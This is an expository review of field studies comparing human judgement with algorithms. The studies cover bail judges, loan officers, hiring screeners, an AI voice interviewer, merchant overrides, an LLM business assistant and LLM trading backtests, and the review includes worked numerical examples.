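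$$\max_w R(x,w) \;\le\; \min_w \bar J(x,w).$$

Rambachan proved that this condition is also sufficient. If it holds, there is some cutoff and some private information that would explain every decision. (The proof covers judges who dislike both kinds of error and have no other reason to release or jail anyone.)

To find $\bar J$, Rambachan uses lenient judges in much the same way as the bank used its lenient officer. Suppose that, among defendants with a given $x$ and $w$, a judge jails a share $d$, and a share $r$ go free and fail to appear. For lenient judges the shares are $d_L$ and $r_L$. At most $d_L + r_L$ of these defendants would fail if everyone went free, so

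$$\bar J = \frac{d_L + r_L - r}{d}.$$

Suppose a judge sees defendants of the same race and age, some with long criminal records and some with short ones. The judge releases many of those with long records, and 40% of those released fail to appear in court. Of the defendants with short records, the judge jails 20%, and another 8% are released and fail to appear. Lenient judges jail only 5% of the short-record group, and 9% are released and fail to appear. If the whole group were released, at most 14% (9% + 5%) would fail to appear. So at most (14 − 8)/20, or 30%, of the short-record defendants the first judge jailed would have failed to appear, compared with 40% of the long-record defendants that judge released.

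No single cutoff can explain this, because it would have to be at least 0.40 and at most 0.30. If the judge jailed ten randomly chosen defendants from the released group with long records and freed ten from the jailed group with short records, also chosen at random, the jail population would stay the same and at least one fewer person would fail to appear on average. Private information from the courtroom can't explain the decisions either, because a judge who used it properly would have released a group with a lower average risk than the group in jail.

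The test can't detect a judge's mistakes unless we limit both what the judge's preferences can depend on and how jailed defendants might have behaved if released. If preferences can depend on every recorded fact, the judge can apply a different risk cutoff to each kind of defendant, and almost any pattern of decisions could be free of mistakes. If jailed defendants might have behaved in any way, we can always suppose the judge foresaw that all of them would break the terms of their release.

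### How many judges fail

In a 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan applied the test to the same New York records, narrowed to about 569,000 cases with 265 judges. The test covered only the 25 busiest judges, each with at least 5,000 cases. There was still too little data to compare defendants with exactly the same characteristics, because sorting them by every recorded fact produced 134,062 groups with an average of about four cases each.

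Rambachan therefore trained a model on other judges' cases and used it to divide defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The model is only moderately accurate. It rated a released defendant who failed to appear as riskier than one who came to court in about 69% of such pairs. But it only has to sort defendants into groups, and the test then uses how the people in those groups actually behaved. Poor sorting would mostly make a judge's mistakes harder to detect.

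| What may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who fail, tested separately | Judges who fail after correction |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The figures are corrected for the number of tests because, with 25 judges and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, we would expect about one to fail by chance. The corrected figures are conservative lower bounds. The lowest is the commonly cited result that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes, which amounts to five of the 25 busiest judges. Those 25 heard about 43% of the cases, but they may not be typical of the other 240.

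The judges who failed were not sensitive enough to differences in risk. Suppose one defendant has an 80% chance of failing to appear and another has a 20% chance. A judge who knows which defendant is riskier but underestimates the gap might act as if the chances were 67% and 33%. For every judge who failed when tested individually, the largest violation involved the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth of defendants. When the test allowed judges' preferences to depend on race and age, three quarters of these largest violations involved Black defendants.

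*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), published by the University of Chicago Crime Lab, applies the same method more fully to the same cases and judges. It therefore can't confirm the result independently, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. At least 64% of judges failed the test when the outcome was either failing to appear or being arrested again. At least 20% failed when judges could give separate weights to failing to appear, non-violent crime and violent crime. A judge who cares much more about violence than about missed court dates can look careless if the score counts both equally.

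Rambachan and Ludwig also estimated how common the mistakes were. They tested judges separately, allowing each judge's preferences to depend on race and age. Among the judges who failed, the estimated bound on the share of decisions affected ranged from 6% to 42%, with a median of 31%. For the median judge, the mistakes were as harmful as an extra 9.9 percentage points of released defendants failing to appear.

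A judge could still fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk. For example, a judge might be reluctant to jail parents, and the records don't include family circumstances. Rambachan and Ludwig point out that this threatens the result only if being a parent also makes people more likely to miss court. Parents who have nobody to look after their children on the day of the hearing could well be more likely to miss it. A judge who fails the test therefore either has inaccurate beliefs or has preferences that the researchers ruled out.

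I find the result fairly convincing as evidence that some judges misjudged risk, because several different assumptions about preferences lead to similar figures. But the evidence predates New York's substantial changes to its bail rules in 2019, and nobody has shown that judges make the same mistakes under the new rules.

### Replacing a judge

Rambachan simulated having a program replace the judges who failed, and scored both by the harm from failures to appear and from unnecessary detention. The result depended on how bad it is to jail someone who would have come to court, compared with releasing someone who fails to appear. If the first is between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as the second, full replacement brought no improvement or made things worse. By the formula above, this range covers any policymaker who would set the cutoff between about 0.23 and 0.44.

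This is because these judges made their detectable mistakes about the safest and riskiest defendants. Their decisions about everyone in between passed the test, and in those cases they may have had useful private information that the program lacked. A program that decided only the extreme cases did at least as well as the judges at every cost ratio, and up to 20% better at some. Replacing the judges in every case could be up to 25% worse.

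These percentages compare worst cases, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Rambachan separately calculates the lowest scores consistent with the data for the judge and for the program. The two scores may rest on different assumptions about the same defendants, so a 20% improvement in the worst case may not be a 20% improvement in practice.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a judge has good judgement, either. A judge who thinks it is hardly ever wrong to jail someone can pass easily by jailing nearly everyone and releasing only the very safest. Such a judge predicts well but decides badly by the standards of a city that wants fewer people in jail. In the simulations, though, replacing judges who had passed could make outcomes worse.

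By pooling judges and comparing them with a single program, Kleinberg and colleagues implicitly assumed that all judges have the same preferences and equally good private information, and that those preferences don't vary with the defendant. Rambachan tests each judge separately and doesn't need these assumptions. The conclusion is narrower, though, because the test identifies some mistakes but doesn't show whether judges or the program decide better overall.

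A court that used judges only for the middle cases would also have to decide when they may overrule the program. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) ask whether judges who overrule a program are using information it lacks or bringing back human bias. This is hard to learn from decisions that judges made without a program.

### Loan officers

Lending seems easier to study than bail, since lenders mainly want profit and keep records of it. But loan officers often know things about applicants that aren't in the file. Tantri (2021), in *Fintech for the Poor*, studied an Indian bank where this soft information was especially important. The bank's incentives made each officer more lenient at certain times of the month, so an applicant refused one week might have gotten a loan in another. Tantri used these loans to learn about people the bank would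 usually turn away. The comparison assumes that similar people apply throughout the month.

Tantri found that, at the same rate of late payment, an algorithm could lend 60% more than loan officers did. Alternatively, it could have 33% fewer late payments at the same approval rate. The gains remained when Tantri prevented the algorithm from discriminating against disadvantaged social classes.

The better option for a bank depends on its payoffs. Suppose our risk-neutral lender makes 100 loans and 10% default, for a profit of 300. Making 60% more loans at the same default rate raises the profit to 480, while keeping to 100 loans and cutting defaults by a third raises it to about 533. A lender that loses only 20 on each default would start with a profit of 700 and would do better to expand, which would raise its profit to 1,120, than to cut defaults, which would raise it to 800.

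*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) studies a Chinese lender that makes small, unsecured loans to businesses, typically about $8,000. The company assigned applicants to loan officers at random. It charged everyone nearly the same interest rate, so the officer's main decision was how much to lend. Liu had more than 30,000 loan contracts from 2011 to 2015 and could see every recorded fact that the officers saw.

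Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment. On the remaining loans, a rule that gave larger sums to the borrowers with the best predicted repayment increased the lender's profit by at least 38%. This gain is also simulated, because the records show only what each borrower did with a loan of one size. A shopkeeper who repaid $5,000 might have struggled with $10,000.

The study is more informative about why the officers did worse. In Liu's model, 147 facts helped to predict repayment, while each officer's decisions depended on between 25 and 56. Officers also reacted too strongly to alarming figures in the accounts, giving borrowers who had them smaller loans than the risk justified. Such figures appeared for 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't. If one borrower in ten defaults, the chance of default is about 16.5% for borrowers with an alarming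 figure and 8.7% for those without one, so most borrowers with an alarming figure would still repay.

Rambachan found roughly the opposite in New York, where judges reacted too little to differences in risk. The two results are compatible, since a person can give too much weight to one conspicuous fact and too little to many less noticeable ones. But they are a reason to be wary of any simple rule for correcting human decisions, such as always making them more or less cautious.

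The officers also had information that the model lacked, because they could telephone applicants and ask about the business. To measure what they learned, Liu trained a separate model to imitate each officer from the recorded facts alone, and treated the difference between the imitation and the officer's real decision as soft information. That difference strongly predicted whether borrowers repaid. Alarming accounts also prompted officers to gather more soft information. The officers were good at finding new facts but poor at combining the ones on paper, so a lender might do best to have them telephone applicants and use a model to combine the facts.

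### When conditions change

Default rates can mislead when two decision-makers see different applicants. If every applicant at one branch has a 99% chance of repaying and every applicant at another has an 88% chance, a risk-neutral lender should accept them all. The branches will then have default rates of 1% and 12%, although they follow the same rule equally well. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) makes this point about groups of borrowers and compares the return on each group's loans instead. It finds that an online lender earned less on loans to Black borrowers and to men, which suggests that these groups got relatively favourable terms. However, that lender had no human underwriters to compare.

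Some of the newest evidence comes from American car loans, where many lenders use both people and automated systems. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, used the fact that automated approval becomes much more common above certain credit scores, which differ by lender. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are otherwise alike, so a difference in their default rates probably comes from the method of approval.

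Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Khoei found no significant difference between people and machines. This is consistent with the randomised experiment in *Rise of the Machines*, in which algorithmic underwriting brought 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates, because people and machines did about equally well on low-risk loans in that experiment, and Khoei could compare them only at fairly high credit scores.

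After the pandemic began, defaults on loans approved by automated systems rose relative to defaults on loans approved by people. The automated systems had learned from a period of stable employment and needed time to recalibrate. Human underwriters made smaller loans for shorter periods. Khoei suggests that they also anticipated layoffs in the worst-hit industries and distrusted credit scores, which were misleadingly high while borrowers were allowed to postpone payments.

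In a broader comparison between lenders, loans from fully automated lenders also got worse compared with loans from lenders that used both methods, especially among borrowers with low incomes and low credit scores. Lenders with human underwriters sent them only slightly more applications, because they couldn't quickly hire and train more underwriters. A company that automates everything in good times may therefore struggle to bring back human judgement when it needs it.

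The pandemic was a single, extreme shock, and the lenders were using scoring systems built on past credit data. A newer system that processes news reports might also have predicted layoffs among waiters and flight attendants, but we can't tell from these records whether it would have lent them less.

It is also unclear how much the lenders lost. Interest rates rose on automated loans relative to loans that people approved. The larger payments may have caused some of the extra defaults, but they also brought in more money from everyone who paid. If our risk-neutral lender could charge enough to gain 12 on a good loan instead of 10, its cutoff would fall from 0.857 to 0.833. An applicant with a 0.85 chance of repaying would then be worth accepting, even though lending to such people would raise the default rate.

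## Field trials of machines that decide or advise

A bank can run a trial to learn about the applicants it refuses. Suppose it has 400 new applicants with the same file as before, and randomly assigns 200 to the loan officer and 200 to the model. The officer again lends to 100 people, of whom 92 repay, and the bank makes 440. The model lends to all 200, of whom 162 repay and 38 default, and the bank loses 660. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, as the rota did earlier. The bank sees what happened under each decider, without having to guess how refused applicants would have behaved or find out what the officer noticed.

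The bank still has to choose what to measure, and when. After a month hardly anyone has had time to default, so the model would seem more profitable because it has twice as many loans earning interest. Profit after three years would be a better guide, but by then the bank may have replaced the model. Randomisation doesn't make up for unmeasured goals either. If the bank's owners also want to keep local shops open, a trial that measures only profit won't show whether the model helps with that, however many applicants it includes.

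Some trials measure profit, as the lending experiment in *Rise of the Machines* did. Employers usually can't, because nobody knows exactly what a new programmer is worth to a company, so hiring trials tend to track offers, acceptances and how long people stay.

### Choosing whom to interview

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports a trial at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get a job offer. The algorithm used only the résumé, which human screeners could also read.

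About 40,000 people applied during the trial, and the algorithm estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, picked at random, got an interview automatically. Human screeners reviewed the other half as usual, along with all the remaining applicants. The interviewers, who decided on the offers, didn't know that a trial was under way.

Screeners on their own interviewed about half of the algorithm's picks, and the automatic interviews raised this to about 80%. (The remaining fifth had withdrawn, mostly to take other jobs.) The extra 30% are the informative group, because the algorithm liked them and people would have turned them down. We can work out their success rate by subtraction:

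$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{offer rate with automatic interviews} - \text{usual offer rate}}{\text{interview rate with automatic interviews} - \text{usual interview rate}}$$

With 400 people in each group, the company would interview 320 in one and 200 in the other. If these interviews led to 104 and 60 offers, the 120 extra interviews would produce 44 extra offers, a success rate of 37%, which is the rate Cowgill found. About 87% of the extra candidates who got an offer accepted it, so the company gained roughly one engineer for every three extra interviews.

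These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview than those both the algorithm and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, judging by the lines of code they added and deleted. Lines of code are a crude measure, since a good programmer may need fewer, but colleagues reviewed every contribution and the company didn't reward volume. Cowgill's paper is an unfinished draft with some comparison figures still blank, so the numbers are provisional.

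The gains came mostly from unconventional candidates, such as people without a referral or a degree from an elite college. This seems odd, because the algorithm had learned from the decisions of people who tended to overlook such candidates. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) suggests this was possible because inconsistency in human decisions works as an accidental experiment.

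Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose which of two candidates to interview, one from a famous university and one from an obscure one. Candidates from obscure universities would pass the interview 50% of the time, and those from famous universities 20% of the time. The recruiters prefer famous universities, but on a whim they pick the candidate from the obscure one in 30% of cases. An algorithm that is given only data on who got an offer, and counts everyone else as a failure, will record a success rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for obscure universities and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for famous ones. It will therefore always pick the candidate from the obscure university, and the pass rate will rise from 29% to 50%.

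If the recruiters had picked the obscure candidate in only 20% of cases, the recorded rates would have been 0.10 and 0.16. The algorithm would then have picked the candidate from the famous university every time, and the pass rate would have fallen from 26% to 20%. An algorithm can therefore do better or worse than the people it learned from, depending on how erratic their choices were.

The trial doesn't show that the company could have done without its screeners. The algorithm could add interviews but never deny one, and its 800 picks accounted for about 30% of the people hired. The other 70% were candidates whom the algorithm had rated below 10% but the screeners had chosen anyway. A lower threshold would have selected some of them, but it would also have required more interviews.

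### Conducting the interview

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a more recent trial that used a machine at the next stage of hiring, the interview. Between March and June 2025, PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms, received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. It randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

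| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Share of starters still employed after a month | 82.0% | 81.9% |

Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. In a survey, 48% of PSG's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would worsen retention, and only 13% that they would improve it.

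The last row of the table, which follows from the two above it, shows that people who started work were equally likely to stay in both groups. Retention was higher with AI interviews only because they led more people to start. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people who started the job after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure is for everyone who accepted an offer, many of whom never started.

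The AI may have gathered more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the fourteen topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters also ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did so in about 7%. However, 5% of applicants refused to talk to the AI, and it broke down in 7% of interviews.

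The result is also harder to interpret because recruiters judged the applicants they had interviewed themselves, whereas the recruiters who judged AI interviews used the recording and transcript of a conversation they had not taken part in. Recruiters gave fewer low scores to applicants the AI had interviewed. Perhaps the AI drew out better answers, or perhaps people are harsher after a tedious conversation than after reading a transcript of one. A trial in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided would help separate these explanations.

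A month is also a short time. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI in recruitment, refers to the outcome as short-horizon retention, and some estimates suggest that up to 60% of American call-centre workers leave each year. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive, so the extra hires don't seem to have come at the expense of quality. (After the trial, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.)

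The measure suits PSG, whose clients want people who turn up and stay, better than it suits the applicants. It counts someone who leaves after three weeks for a better job as a failure, and in both groups nearly 59% of those who left did so by choice.

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, on later work with the same company, reports that offering the choice helped employers and highly skilled applicants but put less experienced applicants at a disadvantage. Whether a company should offer it therefore depends on whose interests count. One possible reason for the disadvantage is that recruiters can draw conclusions about applicants from their choice.

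### Overruling the machine

Many companies let a machine decide but allow people to overrule it. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms set the prices of most products, and managers monitor them and can step in, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues. This protects against absurd errors. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook whose price automatic pricing raised to $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000.

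But people also overrule machines that are right. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha measured the effect on profitability at a car parts retailer. A data-driven tool recommended which parts to remove from which shops, and the company's merchants could choose to keep them. For each part, the retailer followed the tool in about 15% of the shops, chosen at random, and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

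Overrides raised profits on parts whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining parts. A tool that learns from sales records has little data on a new part, while a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age when its brakes wear out. For an old part, the records already reflect most of what the merchant knows, so the merchant may be reacting to something irrelevant, such as a customer who happened to ask for the part that morning.

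A simple calculation shows when an override is likely to help. Suppose the tool's forecast of a part's sales is typically wrong by $a$ units and the merchant's hunch by $h$ units, and the two errors are independent. The most accurate forecast is a weighted average of both, in which the hunch has a weight of

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+h^2}.$$

For an old part, let $a$ be 10 and $h$ be 20. The best weight on the hunch is then 0.2, which gives a typical error of 8.9. A merchant who uses only the hunch has a typical error of 20, twice the tool's 10. For a new part, let $a$ be 30 and $h$ still be 20. The hunch is now better than the tool, and the best weight on it is about 0.69, which gives a typical error of 16.6.

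In both cases the merchant has information that the tool lacks. Private information is therefore not enough to justify an override, because an override usually replaces the tool's forecast instead of adjusting it slightly. The retailer might have done best to let merchants make small adjustments to the forecasts for old parts and overrule them only for new ones.

Even an accurate measure of average profit can undervalue the right to overrule. Suppose overrides cost a shop £1,000 a month in ordinary business but prevent a pricing disaster that would cost £100,000 once every five years, on average. They save an average of £20,000 a year and cost £12,000, so they are worth keeping. But a six-month trial has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case overrides would appear to lose money. A risk-averse owner has even more reason to keep them. This argument doesn't justify the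 car-parts merchants' overrides, since wrongly removing a part from a shop is rarely a disaster, but it matters for systems that set prices or place large orders.

### Advice to small businesses

The person may also make every decision, with the machine only offering suggestions. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this arrangement with 640 small business owners in Kenya. About half got an assistant built on GPT-4 that answered each question over WhatsApp with three to five practical suggestions. The others got a written business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used. The researchers then surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profit four times over two months.

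On average the assistant had no detectable effect (0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16), so a large average benefit is unlikely. But businesses that were performing above the median before the trial did about 15% better with the assistant, and those below it did about 8% worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10%. The evidence for the gain is weaker than for the loss, and the gain's confidence interval just includes zero.

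Owners of strong and weak businesses asked the assistant similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the business had been strong or weak, and it did no better than chance. The groups differed in which advice they followed. The average owner received about 24 suggestions. Weaker owners tended to take up generic ones, and were 11.8 percentage points more likely than similar owners without the assistant to report advertising or cutting prices. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their circumstances, such as using another source of power during blackouts or, in one internet café, renting out gaming accessories.

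Cutting prices can be good advice, but that depends on facts the assistant didn't have. Suppose a stall sells 100 snacks a day at 50 shillings, and each costs 35 to make, for a daily profit of 1,500. If the owner cuts the price to 45, the profit on each snack falls from 15 to 10, and the stall has to sell 150 a day to make the same profit. The owner might expect to sell that many if the only other stall nearby charges 46, but should ignore the suggestion if the people nearby already buy a snack every day.

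A charity deciding whether to hand out the assistant would also have to weigh the winners against the losers. Take one owner who makes 30,000 shillings a month and another who makes 5,000, and apply the estimates of 15% and 8% to their profits. The first gains 4,500 shillings and the second loses 400. Total income rises, but a charity that thinks a shilling is worth more than about eleven times as much to the poorer owner should keep the assistant to itself. No trial could settle this, since it requires a comparison between two people's utilities. (The charity could also offer the assistant only to stronger businesses, though that might be awkward to explain.)

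GPT-4 dates from 2023. Current models can ask about a business before advising on it and help the owner compare suggestions, so they might do more for weaker owners. The trial also had no group with a human mentor, so it doesn't show whether the owners would have chosen more wisely among a mentor's suggestions.

### Human alone, machine alone or both

The hiring and advice trials compared people working alone with people who had some help from a machine, while the car-parts trial compared a machine working alone with a machine under human supervision. Because these comparisons test different things, the same system can do well in one and badly in the other.

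For an old part, the tool's forecast is typically wrong by 10 units and the merchant's by 20. If the merchant averages the two forecasts, the typical error is about 11.2, which is much better than the merchant alone but slightly worse than the tool alone. For the new part, where the typical errors are 30 and 20, averaging gives 18.0, which is better than either. Averaging beats both forecasts as long as neither one's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other's.

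Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, combinations were more promising in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content.

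Comparing a human-machine team with the better partner working alone sets a demanding standard. A company may not know in advance which partner is better, and choosing it from the experiment's results favours whichever was lucky. Where the law requires a person to decide, the machine can't be used alone, and an improvement over unaided people is worth having. But the result counts against the common assumption that adding a human check to a good algorithm must make it safer or more accurate.

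If people gave the right weight to their own judgment and to the machine's advice, the combination would rarely do worse than the better of the two alone. But they have to judge how much to trust the machine in each case, often without learning how earlier cases turned out. People who are good at a task may find this easier, which would fit both the exception for tasks where people outperform the AI and the success of the stronger owners in Kenya.

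When human and algorithmic judgments are combined, the right weight for the human's can be close to zero. In the résumé trial, the company told screeners which candidates the algorithm had picked and asked for their opinion. Leaving aside people who had withdrawn, they approved 85% of its picks, compared with 60% when they judged such candidates without knowing the algorithm had picked them. They also rated the candidates from 1 to 5. These ratings had some power to predict who would pass the interview, but Cowgill found that they added nothing once the algorithm's score was known. The test was somewhat unfair to the screeners, because they knew the algorithm had picked these candidates before they rated them, and they had no chance to show whether they could spot good people among the other 39,200.

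Giving people and machines separate tasks may be more promising than having them make a decision together. In the interview trial, the AI asked the questions and people judged the answers, so nobody had to decide how far to trust a machine's judgment. The study of Chinese loan officers suggested the opposite division, in which people telephone applicants and a model judges them. A voice agent might be able to make those calls too, but a call-centre interview with a fixed list of topics is easier than questioning a shopkeeper about suspicious accounts.

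The result of a comparison also depends on how good the machine is. Columbia Business School describes a company whose sales staff could adjust its list prices locally. Their discretion appeared to bring some benefit, but an analysis suggested that using the same data to optimise prices centrally for each market would have raised profits by up to 27% more. No one tested this estimate in the field. Still, if the company had compared its staff only with its existing price list, it would have concluded that human judgement was best.

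The human side of a comparison can also be too weak. Most trials compare a new system with current practice, which may be easy to improve. Cowgill estimated that a simple formula using a few résumé facts could have delivered 70% to 90% of the algorithm's benefit. Screeners with a good checklist might therefore have closed much of the gap, although the company would probably have needed the full algorithm to find out what to put on the list.

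## Investment backtests, live trading and automated advice

Investment returns are easy to calculate and to compare with those of a whole-market index over the same period. But luck usually affects returns much more than skill does, and higher returns often come with more risk.

### How long it takes to rule out luck

Suppose a fund beats the index by 2 percentage points a year on average, and its lead varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 4 points. The usual measure of whether luck could explain the lead is the t-statistic, which is roughly

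$$t \approx \frac{m}{s}\sqrt{T},$$

where $m$ is the average yearly lead, $s$ is its standard deviation and $T$ is the number of years. Researchers generally look for a value of about 2. This fund has a ratio of 0.5, so it needs about 16 years. Even then it has only an even chance of passing, because luck also moves the measured value, and for an 80% chance it would need about 32 years. In any one year, the fund trails the index 31% of the time.

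Daily records don't shorten the wait. They provide about 252 times as many observations, but the ratio for a single day is about 16 times smaller than for a year, and the two effects cancel.

Luck is even harder to rule out when there are many funds to choose from. Among 1,000 funds with no skill, about 23 should reach a t-statistic of 2 by chance, and those are the most likely to advertise.

Part of a fund's return may also come from its exposure to the market rather than from picking good investments. If the market rises by 10% and cash earns nothing, a fund with 60% of its money in the index and the rest in cash earns 6%. If a fund with the same exposure earned 7%, the extra percentage point would be its alpha. Economists usually also subtract what the fund gained by leaning towards common styles, such as small companies or recent winners, because an investor can buy those exposures cheaply.

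### When a higher return is worse

As with the portfolios in the choice experiments, which of two investments is better can depend on the investor's risk aversion. Suppose a steady portfolio has an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a bold one has 11% and 20%. The certainty equivalent of a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is approximately

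$$CE \approx \mu - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sigma^2,$$

where $\gamma$ measures the investor's risk aversion. With $\gamma = 1$, which corresponds to Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the bold portfolio is worth a certain 9% and the steady one 6.5%. With $\gamma = 4$, the bold portfolio is worth 3% and the steady one 5%. They change places at a $\gamma$ of about 2.7. A contest that ranks portfolios by their final balance ignores this, and will usually favour the bold one.

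*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper account, which trades imaginary money at real prices. From March 11 to August 28, 2026, the account gained 34.5%, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, gained 14.4%. But the account's largest fall from a peak was 26.8%, compared with 6.3% for SPY. It also had a lower Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, so its returns must have been more than twice as variable as SPY's. Ignoring interest, an investor who borrowed to buy enough SPY to match that variability would have earned more over those months.

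The account also provides no evidence about language models. The system includes two language-model analysts, one for company news and one for the wider economy, but throughout the period it ran on fixed fallback rules that bought the ten or so stocks that had risen most over the previous one to three months.

Jia and colleagues then simulated the same period with and without the analysts. Every version gained between 55.5% and 58.7%, so the analysts made little difference. The simulation also returned 25.8 percentage points more than the actual paper-trading account over the dates both covered, partly because some of the account's orders did not go through. That is a large gap given that the people who built the strategy also simulated it, and most evidence about AI trading comes from simulations.

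### Six models in three markets

A backtest simulates trading on past prices. Wang (2026) describes one of the more careful backtests, rta-bench-1, in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. It covers a rising American market from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to 10 of 56 large stocks, without borrowing. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives prices, indicators and recent headlines, and replies with orders. These go through at the next morning's prices, and costs are deducted.

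Wang tested six small and mid-size models in 91 runs, some of which were "blind", meaning that the real company names and dates were hidden. The table gives the models' average return in the blind runs, alongside the returns of some simple alternatives.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
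| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 stocks equally | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

The models all looked like skilled investors in 2022 because they held an average of only 44% of their money in stocks and leaned away from the growth companies that fell furthest. The same caution cost them money in 2026. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

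No run had a significant alpha after Wang subtracted the effects of the market, company size, growth and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep rising). In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return, counting both gains and losses as positive amounts. This doesn't rule out a small edge, because the alpha from a typical run had a standard error of about 7.2 points a year. An agent with a true edge of 3 points a year would need about 23 years to show it. But the average alpha over all the runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these models are very unlikely to share a large edge.

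The models are also hard to rank. Two runs that differed only in the random seed, the number used to generate a run's random choices, finished 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Judging single trades gives more data than judging yearly returns. Wang compared the result of each of 9,101 purchases and sales with what the agent would have earned from random stocks in the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill should average the 50th percentile, and these agents averaged the 54th. The models that traded actively tended to buy stocks with good news, but good news had almost no relation to the next week's returns. When Wang hid the headlines from two models, they earned about as much as before.

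These were not the strongest models available, and they had to make each decision in a single reply, without tools. They did follow instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risky, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. Such an agent could be useful to an investor who knows how much risk they want, even if it picks stocks no better than chance.

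### Tomorrow's news and remembered markets

Backtests often match headlines to prices by date. If a company reports good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, such a backtest lets the program buy at that day's 16:00 price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock for a day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade, or $32 on a $10,000 trade. When it used each headline only after publication and traded at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The 178 headlines published after the close accounted for all of the apparent profit.

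A language model may also remember how stocks moved during the period being tested. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. Hiding the names and dates makes such memories harder to use. Here, seeing the names didn't improve the model's forecasts, and agents that saw them mostly just held more stock. Another model or prompt might make better use of the same memories, so a backtest on years before a model's training ended needs a check of this kind.

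Choosing the stocks with hindsight can distort the results too. Wang's 56 companies are among the largest today, which means they did well in the past. Holding them all equally in 2020 would have earned 40.1%, more than twice as much as SPY, but an investor at the start of 2020 could not have known which 56 to buy.

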